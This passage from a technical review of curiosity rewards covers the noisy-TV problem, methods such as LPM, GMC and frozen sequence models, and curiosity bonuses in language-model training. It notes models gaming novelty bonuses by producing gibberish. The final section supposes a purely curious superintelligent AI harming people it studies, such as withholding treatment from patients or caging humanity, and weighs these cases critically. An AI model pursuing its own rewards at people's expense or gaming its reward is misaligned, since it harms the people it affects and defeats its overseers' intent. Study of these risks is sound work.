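But the variance output learns the average size of the error, whatever its cause. If a recurrent network still predicts 0.5 for a lamp that flashes on every second pull, its squared error is 0.25 each time, as it is for the coin. The variance then rises to 0.25, and the reward disappears before the network has learned the pattern. Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that the method is not guaranteed to subtract only noise. They add that variance estimates can be unreliable for unfamiliar data, which is what a curious agent looks for.

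The 2022 version of the paper, *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*, compares variance subtraction with other methods in a simulated grid of rooms. One action filled about half of the agent's next observation with random numbers. With this noise, the agent rewarded for plain prediction error explored little, while variance subtraction worked almost as well as it did without the noise. Ensembles were also robust to the noise, but RND was not.

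In *Super Mario Bros.* and *Space Invaders*, an added action replaced the screen with a random photograph. With this action available, variance subtraction did better than ICM, RND and plain pixel prediction. Without it, ICM and RND did better than variance subtraction, perhaps because variance subtraction still predicted pixels.

Mavor-Parker and colleagues also found a noisy-television problem built into the Atari game *Bank Heist*. The player drives a getaway car through mazes to rob banks, which reappear in random places whenever the car leaves a maze and comes back. An agent with ICM's features kept leaving and re-entering mazes and dropping dynamite, because it couldn't predict where the banks would appear or when the dynamite would explode. It also scored well, since banks sometimes reappeared on top of the car. With variance subtraction, the agent covered more of the maze but scored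 worse, so a game's score can be a misleading measure of exploration.

In *Curiosity in Hindsight*, Jarrett, Tallec and Altché give the prediction model a learned summary of whatever was unpredictable about each outcome, so that noise no longer counts as a prediction error. This improved exploration in versions of hard Atari games, including *Montezuma's Revenge*, that sometimes repeat the agent's last action.

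### Comparing with an earlier model

Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM), the method Hou and colleagues proposed in 2025, returns to rewarding improvement. Like the 1991 confidence module, it uses a second network to predict the world model's errors. Each step runs as follows:

1. The agent takes action a in state s, and the world model predicts the next observation.
2. The program calculates ε, the logarithm of the mean squared error of this prediction.
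3. The second network, called the error model, estimates what ε would have been on average before the world model's last update.
4. The controller receives the difference as intrinsic reward.

r_int = g(s, a) − ε

Here g(s, a) is the error model's estimate. At regular intervals, the world model trains on the stored observations, and the error model trains on the most recent errors the world model made before this update.

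At lever C, a world model that predicts 0.5 has a squared error of 0.25 before and after each update, so the reward is 0. The program also tests the world model on an observation that the model hasn't yet trained on, so it doesn't measure progress on the same coin flip that the model learned from.

The logarithm makes the reward depend on the ratio of the two errors. A fall from 0.04 to 0.02 earns about 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, and so does a fall from 0.0004 to 0.0002. Changing units from meters to centimeters therefore doesn't change the reward. But at lever B, where the squared error halves with each pull, the reward would stay at 0.69 if the model updated after every pull, even after 20 pulls, when the error is less than a millionth of its starting value. In practice a network's error levels off, which ends the reward, but the formula itself rewards a negligible improvement as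 much as a large one when the ratio is the same.

#### What the theorem proves

Hou and colleagues call their reward a "monotone indicator" of information gain, but their theorem proves less than this. It assumes that the probability of a dataset D, given the network's weights θ, depends only on the mean squared error:

log p(D | θ) = −c log MSE(θ) + constant

It also assumes that the fitted weights, θ_D, explain the data at least as well as the learner's updated beliefs do on average. Under these conditions,

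average of log MSE(θ) over prior beliefs − log MSE(θ_D) ≥ IG / c

where IG is the information gain. If the information gain is 0, the reward is also 0, and the reverse holds under a further condition. For n observations with normally distributed errors, c is n/2.

The bound guarantees a minimum reward for a large information gain, but a larger reward doesn't guarantee a larger information gain. Suppose two learners each receive 1,000 observations and choose between a right rule and a wrong one, with everything measured in base-2 logarithms. The first learner is already 99% sure of the right rule, and the wrong rule's squared error is four times the right rule's. The second thinks the rules equally likely, and the wrong rule's squared error is only 1.4% larger than the right rule's. The first learner gains about 0.01 bits of information and receives a reward of 0.02, while the second gains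 about 1 bit and receives a reward of 0.01.

The reward in the theorem also differs from the one the program calculates. The theorem measures both errors on the data that the new weights were fitted to, and averages over all the weights the learner had considered possible. The program uses an observation that the model hasn't trained on, and averages the past errors of one earlier model. The evidence for LPM is therefore mainly experimental.

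#### Results with and without noise

The simplest experiment used pairs of handwritten digits. A 0 was always followed by the same image, and a 1 by a random digit from 2 to 9. A good reward should soon fall to 0 for both, since neither leaves anything to learn. LPM's reward reached 0 for both after about 150 training steps. Variance subtraction took about 400 and rewarded the two kinds of pair differently until then. A third method, Episodic Novelty through Temporal Distance (EDT), rewards observations unlike those the agent has already seen in the current attempt, and it gave higher rewards to the random digits throughout.

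Hou and colleagues then counted how many of the 2,176 positions in a three-room 3D maze agents reached. In one version, a wall showed random pixels. In another, the agent's view changed to a random photograph when it stood idle. Agents using LPM reached the most positions in both versions, averaging 1,434 and 1,340 over ten runs.

LPM had the highest coverage only when averaged over the three versions of the maze, although the paper says it was highest "across all environments". Without noise, EDT did best, with 1,276 positions according to the figure caption. LPM's overall average of 1,348 implies that it reached about 1,269 in that version, so the two were practically level. LPM also covered about 165 more positions with a noisy wall than without one. Nothing in the method explains this difference, and it is larger than LPM's average lead of 95 positions over the second-best method, so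 chance may account for part of that lead.

The simulated car in a valley, tested with and without the control that produces random readings, shows most clearly what LPM gains and loses. The table shows the share of 100 combinations of position and speed that each method reached, averaged over five runs. EME, like EDT, compares each state with others from the same attempt.

| Method | Without noise | With noise |
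|---|---|---|
| Ensemble disagreement | 91% | 61% |
| ICM's features | 91% | 13% |
| EME | 89% | 32% |
| EDT | 82% | 54% |
| LPM | 77% | 67% |
| RND | 46% | 28% |
| Variance subtraction | 33% | 13% |

LPM came fifth out of seven without noise, well behind ensembles, and first with noise. However, its results with noise varied by about 15 percentage points, so its 6-point lead over ensembles in five runs could easily be chance. The stronger result is that noise reduced LPM's coverage by only an eighth, compared with a third for ensembles.

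In three Atari games, each with and without random photographs as noise, LPM had the highest score in four of the six tests. The noise lowered its score by less than 5% in *Space Invaders* and *Up'n Down*, and hardly changed it in *Ms. Pac-Man*. EME had the highest score in *Space Invaders* without noise, but scored zero with it.

In *Montezuma's Revenge*, LPM began to score within 20 million steps, while RND needed about 50 million. This comparison covers only early learning, since the 2018 RND experiments ran for nearly 2 billion frames. It doesn't show whether LPM would eventually reach as many rooms as RND.

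### When a flat error hides learning

LPM rewards learning only when the error falls, but a network's weights can change in useful ways before then. The recurrent network that predicts 0.5 for an alternating lamp may be slowly developing a memory while its error stays at 0.25. The error can even rise before it falls. Blad and colleagues therefore look for learning in the weights.

Their method, Gradient-Momentum Coupling (GMC), uses the gradient, which indicates how each observation would change each weight. It keeps a running average of past gradients, called momentum. If observations keep pushing a weight in the same direction, its momentum grows, while random pushes in opposite directions mostly cancel out. The score of an observation is

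r_int = (1/√d) Σ | gᵢ mᵢ / sᵢ |

where sᵢ = max(vᵢ, α²qᵢ). Here d is the number of weights, gᵢ is the new observation's gradient for weight i, and mᵢ is the momentum. The averages vᵢ and qᵢ are of the squared gradient and the squared weight, and α is a small constant, 0.01 in the experiments. The absolute value means that an observation also scores highly if it opposes the current direction of change, because it still affects weights that are in motion.

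If learnable observations all push a weight of about 1 by 0.1 in the same direction, its momentum is 0.1, v is 0.01 and each observation scores 0.1 × 0.1 / 0.01 = 1. If noise pushes the weight by 1 in random directions, v is 1. The momentum averages over roughly the last 1,000 observations, so it is typically about 0.02, and so is the score. The small, steady push therefore scores about 50 times as much as the large, random one.

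The lower limit on s makes the reward fade when learning is nearly complete. If the steady push shrinks to 0.001, v falls to 0.000001, but s can't fall below 0.0001, so the score is only 0.01.

#### Noise and difficulty

Blad and colleagues tested the score with an image classifier whose controller chose which group of images to study next. They divided the ten classes in a standard dataset into groups of one, two, three and four. In the noise test, each image received a new random label from its group each time it appeared, so between 0% and 75% of a group's labels were unpredictable. In the difficulty test, each image kept the same random label, so the classifier could in principle memorize them all.

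The table shows the total error during training, relative to training on the groups evenly, so lower figures are better. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs. The last row shows a simple method that rewards recent changes in each group's error.

| Reward | Noise, digits | Noise, CIFAR-10 | Difficulty, digits | Difficulty, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 1.13 | 1.23 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
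| GMC | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 1.01 |
| Change in error | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.00 | 1.14 |

In the noise test, an agent rewarded for prediction error spent far too much time on the noisiest group. GMC avoided this but did no better than studying every group equally. Once there was nothing left to learn from the noise-free group, GMC slightly favored the noisy groups. Their gradients were still large, so even a little leftover momentum gave them a higher score. In an agent with nothing else to learn, this slight preference could bring back the noisy-TV problem.

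In the difficulty test, GMC chose groups in a sensible order, starting with those whose error was falling fastest. In one arrangement of the classes, it trained briefly on a group while progress was quick, switched to groups where progress was faster, and returned when the others had leveled off. But on CIFAR-10 this order didn't speed up learning compared with training evenly on all groups. On the digits, GMC did somewhat better than even training, and rewarding prediction error, which selects the hardest group first, did better still.

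The tests also don't examine the main argument for GMC. On CIFAR-10, GMC selected the groups in the same order as the method that tracks changes in error, so the experiment contained no case of hidden learning. Blad and colleagues acknowledge this and leave such a test for later.

#### Six rooms

GMC's benefit was clearer when it replaced prediction error as ICM's reward. This change let an agent get through the chain of six closed rooms. With two rooms, where the agent needs no help exploring, ICM did slightly worse than an agent without curiosity, but GMC did not. GMC's advantage over ICM grew with the number of rooms. With six rooms, ICM's agent kept turning around, while the GMC agent turned less than it had in any of the smaller versions.

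The experiment doesn't show whether GMC is better than other ways of resisting noise, because the comparison included neither ensembles nor LPM.

### Using a frozen sequence model

All of these methods train a world model while the agent explores. Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model with fixed weights could supply the reward instead. A sequence model can predict the next item from the items before it, and through in-context learning its predictions may improve as the sequence gets longer, even though its weights don't change. If such a model has trained on enough different environments, its predictions can come close to those of an ideal Bayesian learner.

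With a frozen model, a program can test what an observation taught by hiding it. One of the rewards in the paper adds up the improvement in all later predictions:

r_sum = Σ [ log₂ P(later observation | history) − log₂ P(later observation | history with xₜ hidden) ]

The sum runs over every observation after xₜ, and each prediction uses all the observations before it. For example, the first flip of a coin whose bias could be anything gives 0.279 bits of information about the bias. r_sum averages 0.082 bits if one more flip follows, 0.218 bits if nine follow, and 0.272 bits if 99 follow. If the model already knows the coin is fair, r_sum is always 0.

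Another reward measures how much better the model could predict the same observation after learning from it. After heads, the probability of another head rises from 1/2 to 2/3, which gives a reward of log₂(4/3), or 0.415 bits. This is more than the true information gain, while r_sum is always less than the true gain on average in settings like this one.

#### Why it fails in general

Coin flips are independent once the bias is known, but in most environments what happens next also depends on where the agent is. Suppose an agent has learned every detail of a building with a machine that sends it to one of four rooms at random. The agent learns nothing about the building by using the machine. But if the program hides where the agent landed, the model has only a 1/4 chance of correctly predicting what the agent will see next. Revealing the room improves that prediction by 2 bits. The agent would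 earn this reward every time it used the machine, so the machine is a noisy TV for r_sum.

Elmoznino and colleagues prove that this kind of problem affects any reward based on a finite number of a frozen model's predictions. There is always some environment in which the reward's average differs from the information gain. The proof constructs two environments that give the same average reward but different amounts of information. It doesn't show how large the difference is in ordinary environments, so a biased reward may still be useful.

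The second reward is impractical to calculate because the model would have to learn from an observation and then predict it again from the same starting point, but a sequence model can only continue from where the sequence ends. Testing the predictions much later in the sequence could in theory recover the information gain, but only with an infinite gap followed by an infinite sequence.

#### Where it works

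The results are better for experimental design, where each outcome depends on the agent's action and some fixed unknown facts, but not on the current state. Mastermind is an example, because the feedback on a guess depends only on the guess and the secret code. Here r_sum approaches the information gain as the sequence gets longer. The second reward can also be calculated, because the program can use the model to predict what would happen if the agent repeated its last action.

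Elmoznino and colleagues ran three experiments of this kind. One used Mastermind. In another, the agent measured an unknown surface one point at a time, and the surface had noisy areas arranged in a checkerboard. Agents trained with either reward learned to choose informative points and did as well as agents trained directly on the final test. Agents rewarded for surprise preferred the noisy squares and did worse than agents that chose points at random.

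In the third experiment, agents had to discover how potions transform stones. Without noise, surprise and r_sum both worked well. When one type of stone gave random results, surprise again did worse than random choice, and r_sum did best. All three experiments are in the class where the theory predicts success, so they don't show how harmful the bias would be outside it.

Much of the work happens before exploration begins, because the designer must first train the sequence model on many similar environments. That training used random actions, so the model's predictions may become less reliable when a skilled agent collects very different data. The program also calculates rewards only at the end of each attempt, which suits short experiments better than a robot that never restarts.

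### Cost, robustness and assumptions

The table compares what each method adds to an agent that already has one world model.

| Method | Added cost | Main assumption | Likely weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble disagreement | Several full models, or small ones that share a world model | Models agree once they have enough data | Slow to lose interest in rich noise |
| Variance subtraction | A second output | The variance measures noise and not ignorance | Can mistake slow learning for noise |
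| LPM | A second network | Learning lowers the error | Misses learning while the error is flat |
| GMC | Three averages per weight and a gradient for each observation | Noise has no lasting direction | Also rewards useless memorization |
| Frozen sequence model | Training on many environments in advance | Predictions match an ideal learner's | Biased when outcomes depend on the current state |

Only Blad and colleagues measured the required computation in detail. In the room experiments, ICM ran at about 2,600 steps a second and the version with GMC at about 2,500. Hou and colleagues estimate that LPM needs about as much computation as variance subtraction and less than an ensemble, but give no running times. How much computation an ensemble needs depends on its design. Sekar and colleagues found that Plan2Explore's five models added little because they are small and share one world model.

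Robustness is harder to compare, because each group of researchers chose its own environments and type of noise. Variance subtraction was almost unaffected by noise in its inventors' grid of rooms, yet it came close to last in the valley that Hou and colleagues used. Nobody seems to have tested LPM and GMC together. A designer who expects little noise has reason to prefer an ensemble, which did best in the valley when there was no noise. The evidence for LPM is better where the agent can trigger noise itself.

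What the agent observes can matter as much as the reward. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) describes a world in which half of the locations show random pictures. RND fell into the noisy-TV trap when it received the pictures, but avoided it when it received only the agent's position. With position alone, the final world model had an error of 2.22. Random exploration reached 2.35 ± 0.38, so RND may have been no better than chance exploration. Its reward did not favor the learnable half of the world, and late in training the agent still spent only 53% of its time there. Rewarding plain prediction error left the world model with an error of more than 5.5.

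The same paper shows why LPM's averaging matters. When the reward for improvement compared errors on only a single observation, the agent was also rewarded for noise and could do worse than with random exploration.

Most of these methods are designed to approximate information gain as the ideal, but even a perfect estimate would not always produce the best exploration. Viteri and colleagues proved that a reward for surprise can make an agent skip a more informative inspection. They also found that the policies that maximize a reward based on information gain are not always the most informative.

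## Curiosity rewards for language models

The agents in the earlier sections explored mazes, games and rooms. A language model explores by writing text, so it is less obvious what it could be curious about. Several recent training methods reward curiosity or novelty, but most do so by measuring how unusual the model's own writing is. Few reward a model for learning how something outside it behaves.

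### Why training narrows a model's answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To train it by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as competition mathematics, developers have it write several solutions to each problem. A program checks the final answers, and training makes the correct solutions more likely and the wrong ones less likely. A common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), subtracts the group's average score from each solution's score and divides by the standard deviation. If 4 of 16 solutions are correct and score 1, and the rest score 0, each correct solution gets 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all 16 fail, every result is 0 and the model learns nothing, as with the combination lock in the first section.

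Suppose a model solves a problem by algebra 40% of the time, solves it by geometry 10% of the time, and fails the rest of the time. Both methods earn the same reward, but training reinforces algebra four times as often, so geometry gradually disappears from the samples. *Navigate the Unknown* (Gao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained this way soon converge on similar answers. Researchers call this loss of variety "entropy collapse".

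Developers can make a language model's outputs more varied by raising the temperature, a setting that makes unlikely tokens more common. But as *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) points out, a model can write many different versions of a solution that all follow the same strategy.

### The four ingredients

Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, argue that current language-model agents explore at random and not out of curiosity. Schmidhuber is one of the authors. They identify four ingredients that recur in research on artificial curiosity:

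1. a component that can learn to predict the environment
2. updates to that component from the current interaction
3. a reward derived from its improvement
4. actions chosen for that reward

They interpret the third ingredient broadly enough to include rewards for prediction error, so the 1990 system qualifies. An agent that must decide what to study also needs a fifth ingredient, the ability to choose what to predict.

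Drawing many samples from a model provides none of the four parts of artificial curiosity. The model predicts its own next token rather than what the environment will do, and sampling does not change its weights. Nothing measures whether its predictions improve, so it has no signal for choosing actions that would improve them. Searching through a tree of partial solutions changes which outputs are kept, and retrieving documents changes what the model reads, but neither changes how it predicts.

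Amayuelas and colleagues give the example of an agent studying a new material. An agent that merely samples will think of many hypotheses and test them in arbitrary order. A curious agent works out what each hypothesis predicts for each possible experiment, runs the most informative one, and uses the result to choose the next. Schmidhuber's two betting modules similarly chose experiments whose outcomes they predicted differently.

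The best reply is that a language model agent does learn from interaction, through in-context learning, as its observations accumulate in its context (the text the model can currently read). Amayuelas and colleagues accept that this can satisfy the first two ingredients, but they answer that the agent still doesn't choose actions in order to learn from them, and it loses the improvement when the observations drop out of its context.

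The point about choosing actions is stronger than the point about memory. Amayuelas and colleagues add lasting memory to the original four requirements, but an agent could investigate well for a whole session and then lose its notes. They also say that prompting alone can't fix either problem. Yet WorldLLM, one of their own examples of a curious system, never changes the model's weights. It keeps a list of hypotheses in ordinary language, revises them after each round of observations, and seeks out observations that the hypotheses predict badly. Elmoznino and colleagues likewise trained agents to seek information using a frozen model. The system around a language model can therefore supply what the model lacks.

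Amayuelas and colleagues suggest testing for curiosity through an agent's behavior when its inner workings are hidden. For example, a curious agent should prefer the more informative of two actions that are equally useful for its task, and this preference should disappear when the curiosity signal is switched off.

Another reply is that reinforcement learning does change a model's weights. Amayuelas and colleagues object that this happens between episodes, too late to guide the agent's next action. This objection matters for a model in use after training, but less for the methods below, where the model explores during training.

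### Rewarding the model's own surprise

Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, first tried counting how often a model had written similar solutions, but most solutions fell into the same few groups. They then used the model's own surprise, the average over a solution's T tokens:

B = −(1/T) Σ log P(token | question and earlier tokens)

This is the logarithm of perplexity, a standard measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. The total reward is

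r + ω min( |r| / κ, αB )

where r is the score for correctness, κ limits the bonus, α scales it, and ω falls during training.

Suppose a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one −1, with ω = 1, κ = 2 and α = 0.5. A familiar correct solution with a surprise of 0.2 earns 1.1, and an unusual one with a surprise of 0.8 earns 1.4. Wrong solutions with the same surprises earn −0.9 and −0.6. With the bonus, unusual correct solutions therefore receive the highest reward and confident mistakes the lowest.

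This is a reward for prediction error, but the model is predicting its own writing. Averaged over the model's samples, the surprise is the randomness of its choices, so the model can increase its reward by writing more randomly. Gibberish is therefore the equivalent of the noisy TV, and the model can produce it at any time. The limit on the bonus keeps the reward for gibberish below that for any correct answer. In the example, however, gibberish with a surprise of 10 would get −0.5, more than either of the other wrong solutions. On a problem the model can't yet solve, gibberish would get the highest reward.

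Dai and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion weights. Its average score on four mathematics benchmarks was 48.2 with GRPO and 50.6 with the curiosity bonus. When they never reduced the bonus, the score was again 48.2. The best schedule kept the bonus strong early in training and then removed it abruptly.

Amayuelas and colleagues cite this bonus as an example of predicting the wrong thing. Dai and colleagues also tested another reward, which comes closer to having all four ingredients. They gave the model several "value heads" that each learn to predict from a partial solution whether the final answer will be correct. Each head trains on a different sample of the solutions, and the bonus is the standard deviation of the heads' predictions.

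This method applies ensemble disagreement to the checker's verdict. The heads learn from that verdict, which comes from outside the model, and the bonus steers the model toward solutions whose outcomes the heads still predict differently. If a partial solution succeeds half the time, the heads' predictions should eventually converge, so the solution stops earning the bonus. With a different training algorithm, PPO, the average score was 46.5 without the bonus, 46.6 with two heads and 48.6 with sixteen.

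### Rewarding unfamiliar solutions

Gao and colleagues instead applied random network distillation (RND) to a model's written reasoning. Their method, first called i-MENTOR and later IMAGINE, gives RND's predictor network each complete solution and rewards the model for the predictor's error. They found that rewarding every partial solution worked poorly. For example, five solutions totaling 2,434 tokens would give the predictor 2,434 inputs, most of them short openings.

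Gao and colleagues give the bonus only to wrong solutions, to encourage exploration on problems the model can't yet solve. They add it after GRPO has compared the solutions, so it never lowers a solution's result.

One test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. With 51, 86, 73 and 11, it can reach 92 by calculating (86 − 73) × 11 − 51. On puzzles with four numbers, the curiosity bonus raised average accuracy over five runs from 39% to 47%. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, accuracy rose from 30% to 36.7%, which is weak evidence because it is only two more of the 30 problems.

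This method rewards novelty, and the endless supply of new wrong solutions is its version of the noisy TV. In the earlier group of 16 solutions, each wrong one had a result of −0.58. A bonus larger than 0.58 would make the result positive, so training would make that wrong solution more likely. The method also lacks the first of the four ingredients, because RND's predictor learns nothing about the problem.

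Punjwani and Goldblum (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, made the opposite choice and gave an RND bonus only to correct solutions. When they gave it to all solutions, training became unstable because the model could get more reward by producing "novel garbage". Even with the restriction, adding the bonus directly to a model's training slightly lowered its accuracy in mathematics. Its scores on tests of other abilities, including general knowledge, fell below what they were before training. Training doesn't repair this kind of damage because a mathematics checker can't detect it.

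They therefore separated exploring from learning:

1. One or more copies of the model, called explorers, train with the novelty bonus.
2. A filter keeps the shortest correct solution to each problem, up to 500 in all, and removes any that are repetitive or too long.
3. A separate copy, the student, learns to imitate these solutions.
4. The student then trains on correctness alone, and can become the starting point for another round.

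The table gives average results on five mathematics benchmarks for a model with 1.7 billion weights. DAPO is a variant of GRPO.

| Training | Correct on one attempt | At least one of 64 attempts correct |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 43.4% | 73.8% |
| DAPO | 45.6% | 74.6% |
| DAPO with novelty bonus | 45.1% | 74.4% |
| DAPO, four times as long | 47.3% | 76.2% |
| Separate explorer, one round | 48.9% | 77.8% |

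Splitting the same number of reinforcement learning updates over several rounds raised single-attempt accuracy to 51.8%. This is stronger evidence for novelty rewards than the earlier results, since the student beat a model that had trained for four times as long. But filtering and imitation also contributed to the improvement. Results were best with a moderate bonus, which suggests that novelty itself made some difference.

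Rewording can act as a noisy TV even among correct solutions, because it can make familiar reasoning look new. Over successive rounds, the students' wording became less varied while their accuracy improved. Punjwani and Goldblum conclude that varied wording is not a useful target for exploration.

### Disagreement about the next token

Surprise at a token can mean that the model doesn't know how to continue, or just that several continuations are equally good. Riaz, Umer and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery*, tried to separate the two. They attached five small sets of trainable weights, called adapters, to one frozen model, so that each adapter gives its own prediction of the next token. The bonus is the mutual information:

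MI = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

Here H is entropy, or expected surprise. Suppose two adapters both give "big" and "large" a 50% chance of coming next. Each term is then 1 bit and the bonus is 0, so harmless variation in wording gets no bonus when the adapters assign it the same probabilities. If one adapter instead gives "add" a 100% chance and the other gives "multiply" a 100% chance, the average prediction still has an entropy of 1 bit, but each separate prediction has an entropy of 0, so the bonus is 1 bit.

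Riaz and colleagues used the method to search for better solutions to four mathematical problems, such as fitting 26 circles into a square. On three of them, its best solution was better than the original method's. By the end, it was also trying a more varied mix of algorithm types, with an average entropy of 1.42 bits, compared with 0.65 without the bonus. They ran each test only once, so chance could account for some of the difference.

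The adapters soon became identical when they trained on the same solutions, so Riaz and colleagues added a term that pushes them apart. This keeps the bonus from vanishing too early, but it may also preserve disagreement where there is nothing left to learn. The predictions are still about the model's own text, which Amayuelas and colleagues would not count as predicting the environment.

### Choosing goals by learning progress

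Learning progress is easier to apply when a language model acts in a world with many possible goals. In *MAGELLAN*, Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model in Little-Zoo, a text game in which an agent picks up objects, grows plants and feeds animals. Of the game's 25,000 goals, 80% were impossible, such as growing a lion without water for the plants its prey would eat. Only 0.1% involved the hardest task, growing carnivores.

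Impossible goals create the noisy-TV problem here, because an agent that preferred the goals it failed at most would keep attempting them. An agent that chose all goals equally often would attempt to grow a carnivore only once in 1,000 episodes.

MAGELLAN uses a second copy of the language model to predict the agent's chance of success at each goal. It compares the current prediction with that of an earlier version of the predictor:

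progress = | predicted success now − predicted success earlier |

A goal's progress is the absolute change in its predicted success, so a rise from 0.30 to 0.45 gives a progress of 0.15. The agent usually picks goals with a probability proportional to their progress, and sometimes picks one at random. The predicted success of an impossible goal soon settles near 0, so the goal shows no progress. Drops in predicted success also count as progress, which brings the agent back to goals it has begun to forget, as Chartouny and colleagues recommended.

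The predictor also generalizes between goals with similar descriptions. If the agent gets better at growing one plant, the estimates for other plants can rise before it has tried them. On new goals, the estimates were wrong by 11 percentage points on average, compared with 53 for a method that tracked each goal separately.

Over eight runs of 500,000 episodes, MAGELLAN was the only method without expert help to reach 90% success in every category of goal. Another method learned faster, but the researchers had given it the categories, with all the impossible goals already grouped together.

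MAGELLAN comes closer to having all four ingredients than the bonuses for unusual writing do. It predicts the result of acting in an environment, learns from each attempt, and uses changes in its predictions to choose what to practice. But it measures improvement in the agent's skill, not in a model of the world. It also uses this improvement only to choose which goal the agent attempts, and the agent is then rewarded for reaching that goal.

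Past progress gives no guidance about goals the agent has never achieved. Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel (2026), in *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models*, point out that it also doesn't account for how learning one task can help with others. Before training, they ask a language model which tasks should help with which others, and what an agent should be able to do before attempting each one. The agent can then prioritize a simple skill, such as collecting wood, because many other tasks depend on it.

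They tested this on 256 goals in the survival game Craftax. The method made substantial progress toward some individual target goals on which an agent guided only by past progress made little or none. When the aim was to learn all 256 goals, the gains were modest for an agent limited to basic actions and larger for one that could reuse skills it had learned. The extra guidance comes from the language model's prior knowledge of such tasks, so it helps most on goals where the agent has not yet made any measurable progress.

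## Curiosity as an open-ended goal, and its risks

Most of the agents in the earlier sections explored games, mazes and simulations, where they could do little harm. A much more capable machine with the same goal could experiment on people and the things they depend on. Elon Musk and Schmidhuber have each argued that such a machine would pose little threat, because it would find people interesting. Critics reply that scientists often harm what they study.

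### What the reward leaves out

In 2008, as in his earlier papers, Schmidhuber set aside the possibility that curiosity may "kill the cat" by harming the agent's own performance. The reward of a purely curious agent has no term for harm to anyone else.

Suppose such an agent can study a disease in two ways. It expects to save 40,000 bits by observing ten patients during treatment, and 41,000 by observing them without it. If its only reward is compression progress, it withholds the treatment, because the patients' suffering affects its reward only as data to compress.

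A designer could subtract a penalty for harm from the agent's reward. At 500 bits per patient, the harmful experiment is worth 36,000 bits and the agent chooses the other one. But if withholding treatment were expected to yield 50,000 bits, it would still be worth 45,000 after the penalty. The penalty would have to exceed the value of any discovery the agent might expect, and the program would also need a reliable way to recognize harm.

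Schmidhuber's answer to these risks is to teach AIs much as we raise children. In The Hindu's interview *AIs won't really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (2017), he says children explore freely but get punished if they burn ants with a lens. Curiosity leads the child to burn the ants, and the punishment, a negative extrinsic reward, stops the child. He concedes that nobody can prove a learner will always do the right thing, especially one smarter than its teachers.

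### The case that a curious machine would be safe

Musk described his plan for the AI company xAI in July 2023. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, quotes and criticizes it in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023). Musk said that he would pause the development of superintelligence if he could, but did not think this realistic. His alternative was a "maximally curious" AI, which he expected to be "pro-humanity". The argument needs four premises:

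1. Developers can build a machine whose main aim is to understand the universe.
2. The machine will find humanity more interesting than whatever could replace it.
3. It will preserve what interests it.
4. The people it preserves will live well.

Musk stated the first two and supported the second by saying that Earth is "vastly more interesting than Mars". His conclusion also requires the others.

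He also had two reasons for preferring curiosity to a moral code. One was that a developer who programs morality has to decide whose morality to use. The other was the "Waluigi effect", the theory that teaching an AI what is good also makes it easy for the AI to turn into the opposite. The effect is named after Luigi's villainous double in the *Mario* games.

Alexander sympathizes with the first reason but sees little evidence for the second. He points out that OpenAI trained ChatGPT hard not to praise Hitler, but he had never seen this training flip it into a Nazi. If the effect were real, it would threaten Musk's plan too, because a maximally curious AI could flip into one that prefers moon dust to cities.

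Schmidhuber's argument doesn't depend on the machine's interest lasting. In an interview with The Hindu, he predicts that AIs will be "super interested in us" as long as they don't understand life and civilization. After that, he expects them to be more interested in other AIs and to move into space, where there is a billion times more sunlight than on Earth. In *Juergen Schmidhuber*, an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, he says they will lose interest in life once they understand it, as people do with things they understand. His 1990 system had the same kind of boredom on a smaller scale.

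He thinks people will be safe even then, because serious conflict arises between those who compete for the same goals. People are smarter than frogs but don't want to exterminate them. In BCG's *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, he makes the same point about ants, whose total weight is still comparable to that of all humans.

### Is being interesting enough?

Rewards for learning progress fade by design, which is a problem for Musk's second premise. Suppose studying humanity yields 1,000 units of progress for a machine in the first year and then 10% less each year than the year before, while another use of the same resources would yield 100 units every year. From the 23rd year on, studying humanity yields less than the alternative.

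Even if the new inventions, books and quarrels that people keep producing were worth a steady 50 units a year, the machine would still do better with the alternative. A defender therefore has to assume that the machine will always learn more from people than from any other use of the resources they occupy. Alexander doubts this, and suggests that after a thousand years of studying humans, the machine might find intelligent lizard-people more interesting.

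Resources matter because a machine with plenty of them wouldn't have to choose. Schmidhuber's point about sunlight gives AIs a reason to expand into space, but not to leave Earth's share unused. His comparison with frogs is also only partly reassuring, because he acknowledges in the same interview that people have accidentally exterminated many species. A developer who drains a marsh kills its frogs without wishing them harm, and the survival of frogs elsewhere doesn't help them.

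Even a machine that stayed interested in people might harm them. Alexander points out that scientists have built colonies of happy, well-adjusted rats, learned what they wanted to know, and gone back to timing how long rats struggle before they drown. A machine that wanted to understand human happiness might keep half of humanity miserable as a control group. A reward for rare experiences can also favor danger without anyone intending it, as it did when the random network distillation agents danced with skulls.

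Biologists often protect the species they study, which supports the third premise. But they may also care about animals for reasons other than curiosity, and they work under ethical rules. A zoo can preserve a species in cages, so the third premise can hold without the fourth.

The machine might not need living people. Alexander imagines it dissecting a few thousand people, learning the basic principles, and from then on running simulations that use few resources. The best reply is that a simulation contains only what its designer has understood, so real people could still surprise the machine. It would then have a reason to keep some people alive, but in whatever conditions taught it the most.

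What the machine finds interesting about people also matters. Alexander imagines that fingerprints turn out to be the most complex thing about us, while our food culture follows from a few taste receptors. The machine might then grow a trillion fingers in vats and feed everyone on nutrient sludge.

### Whether anyone could build it

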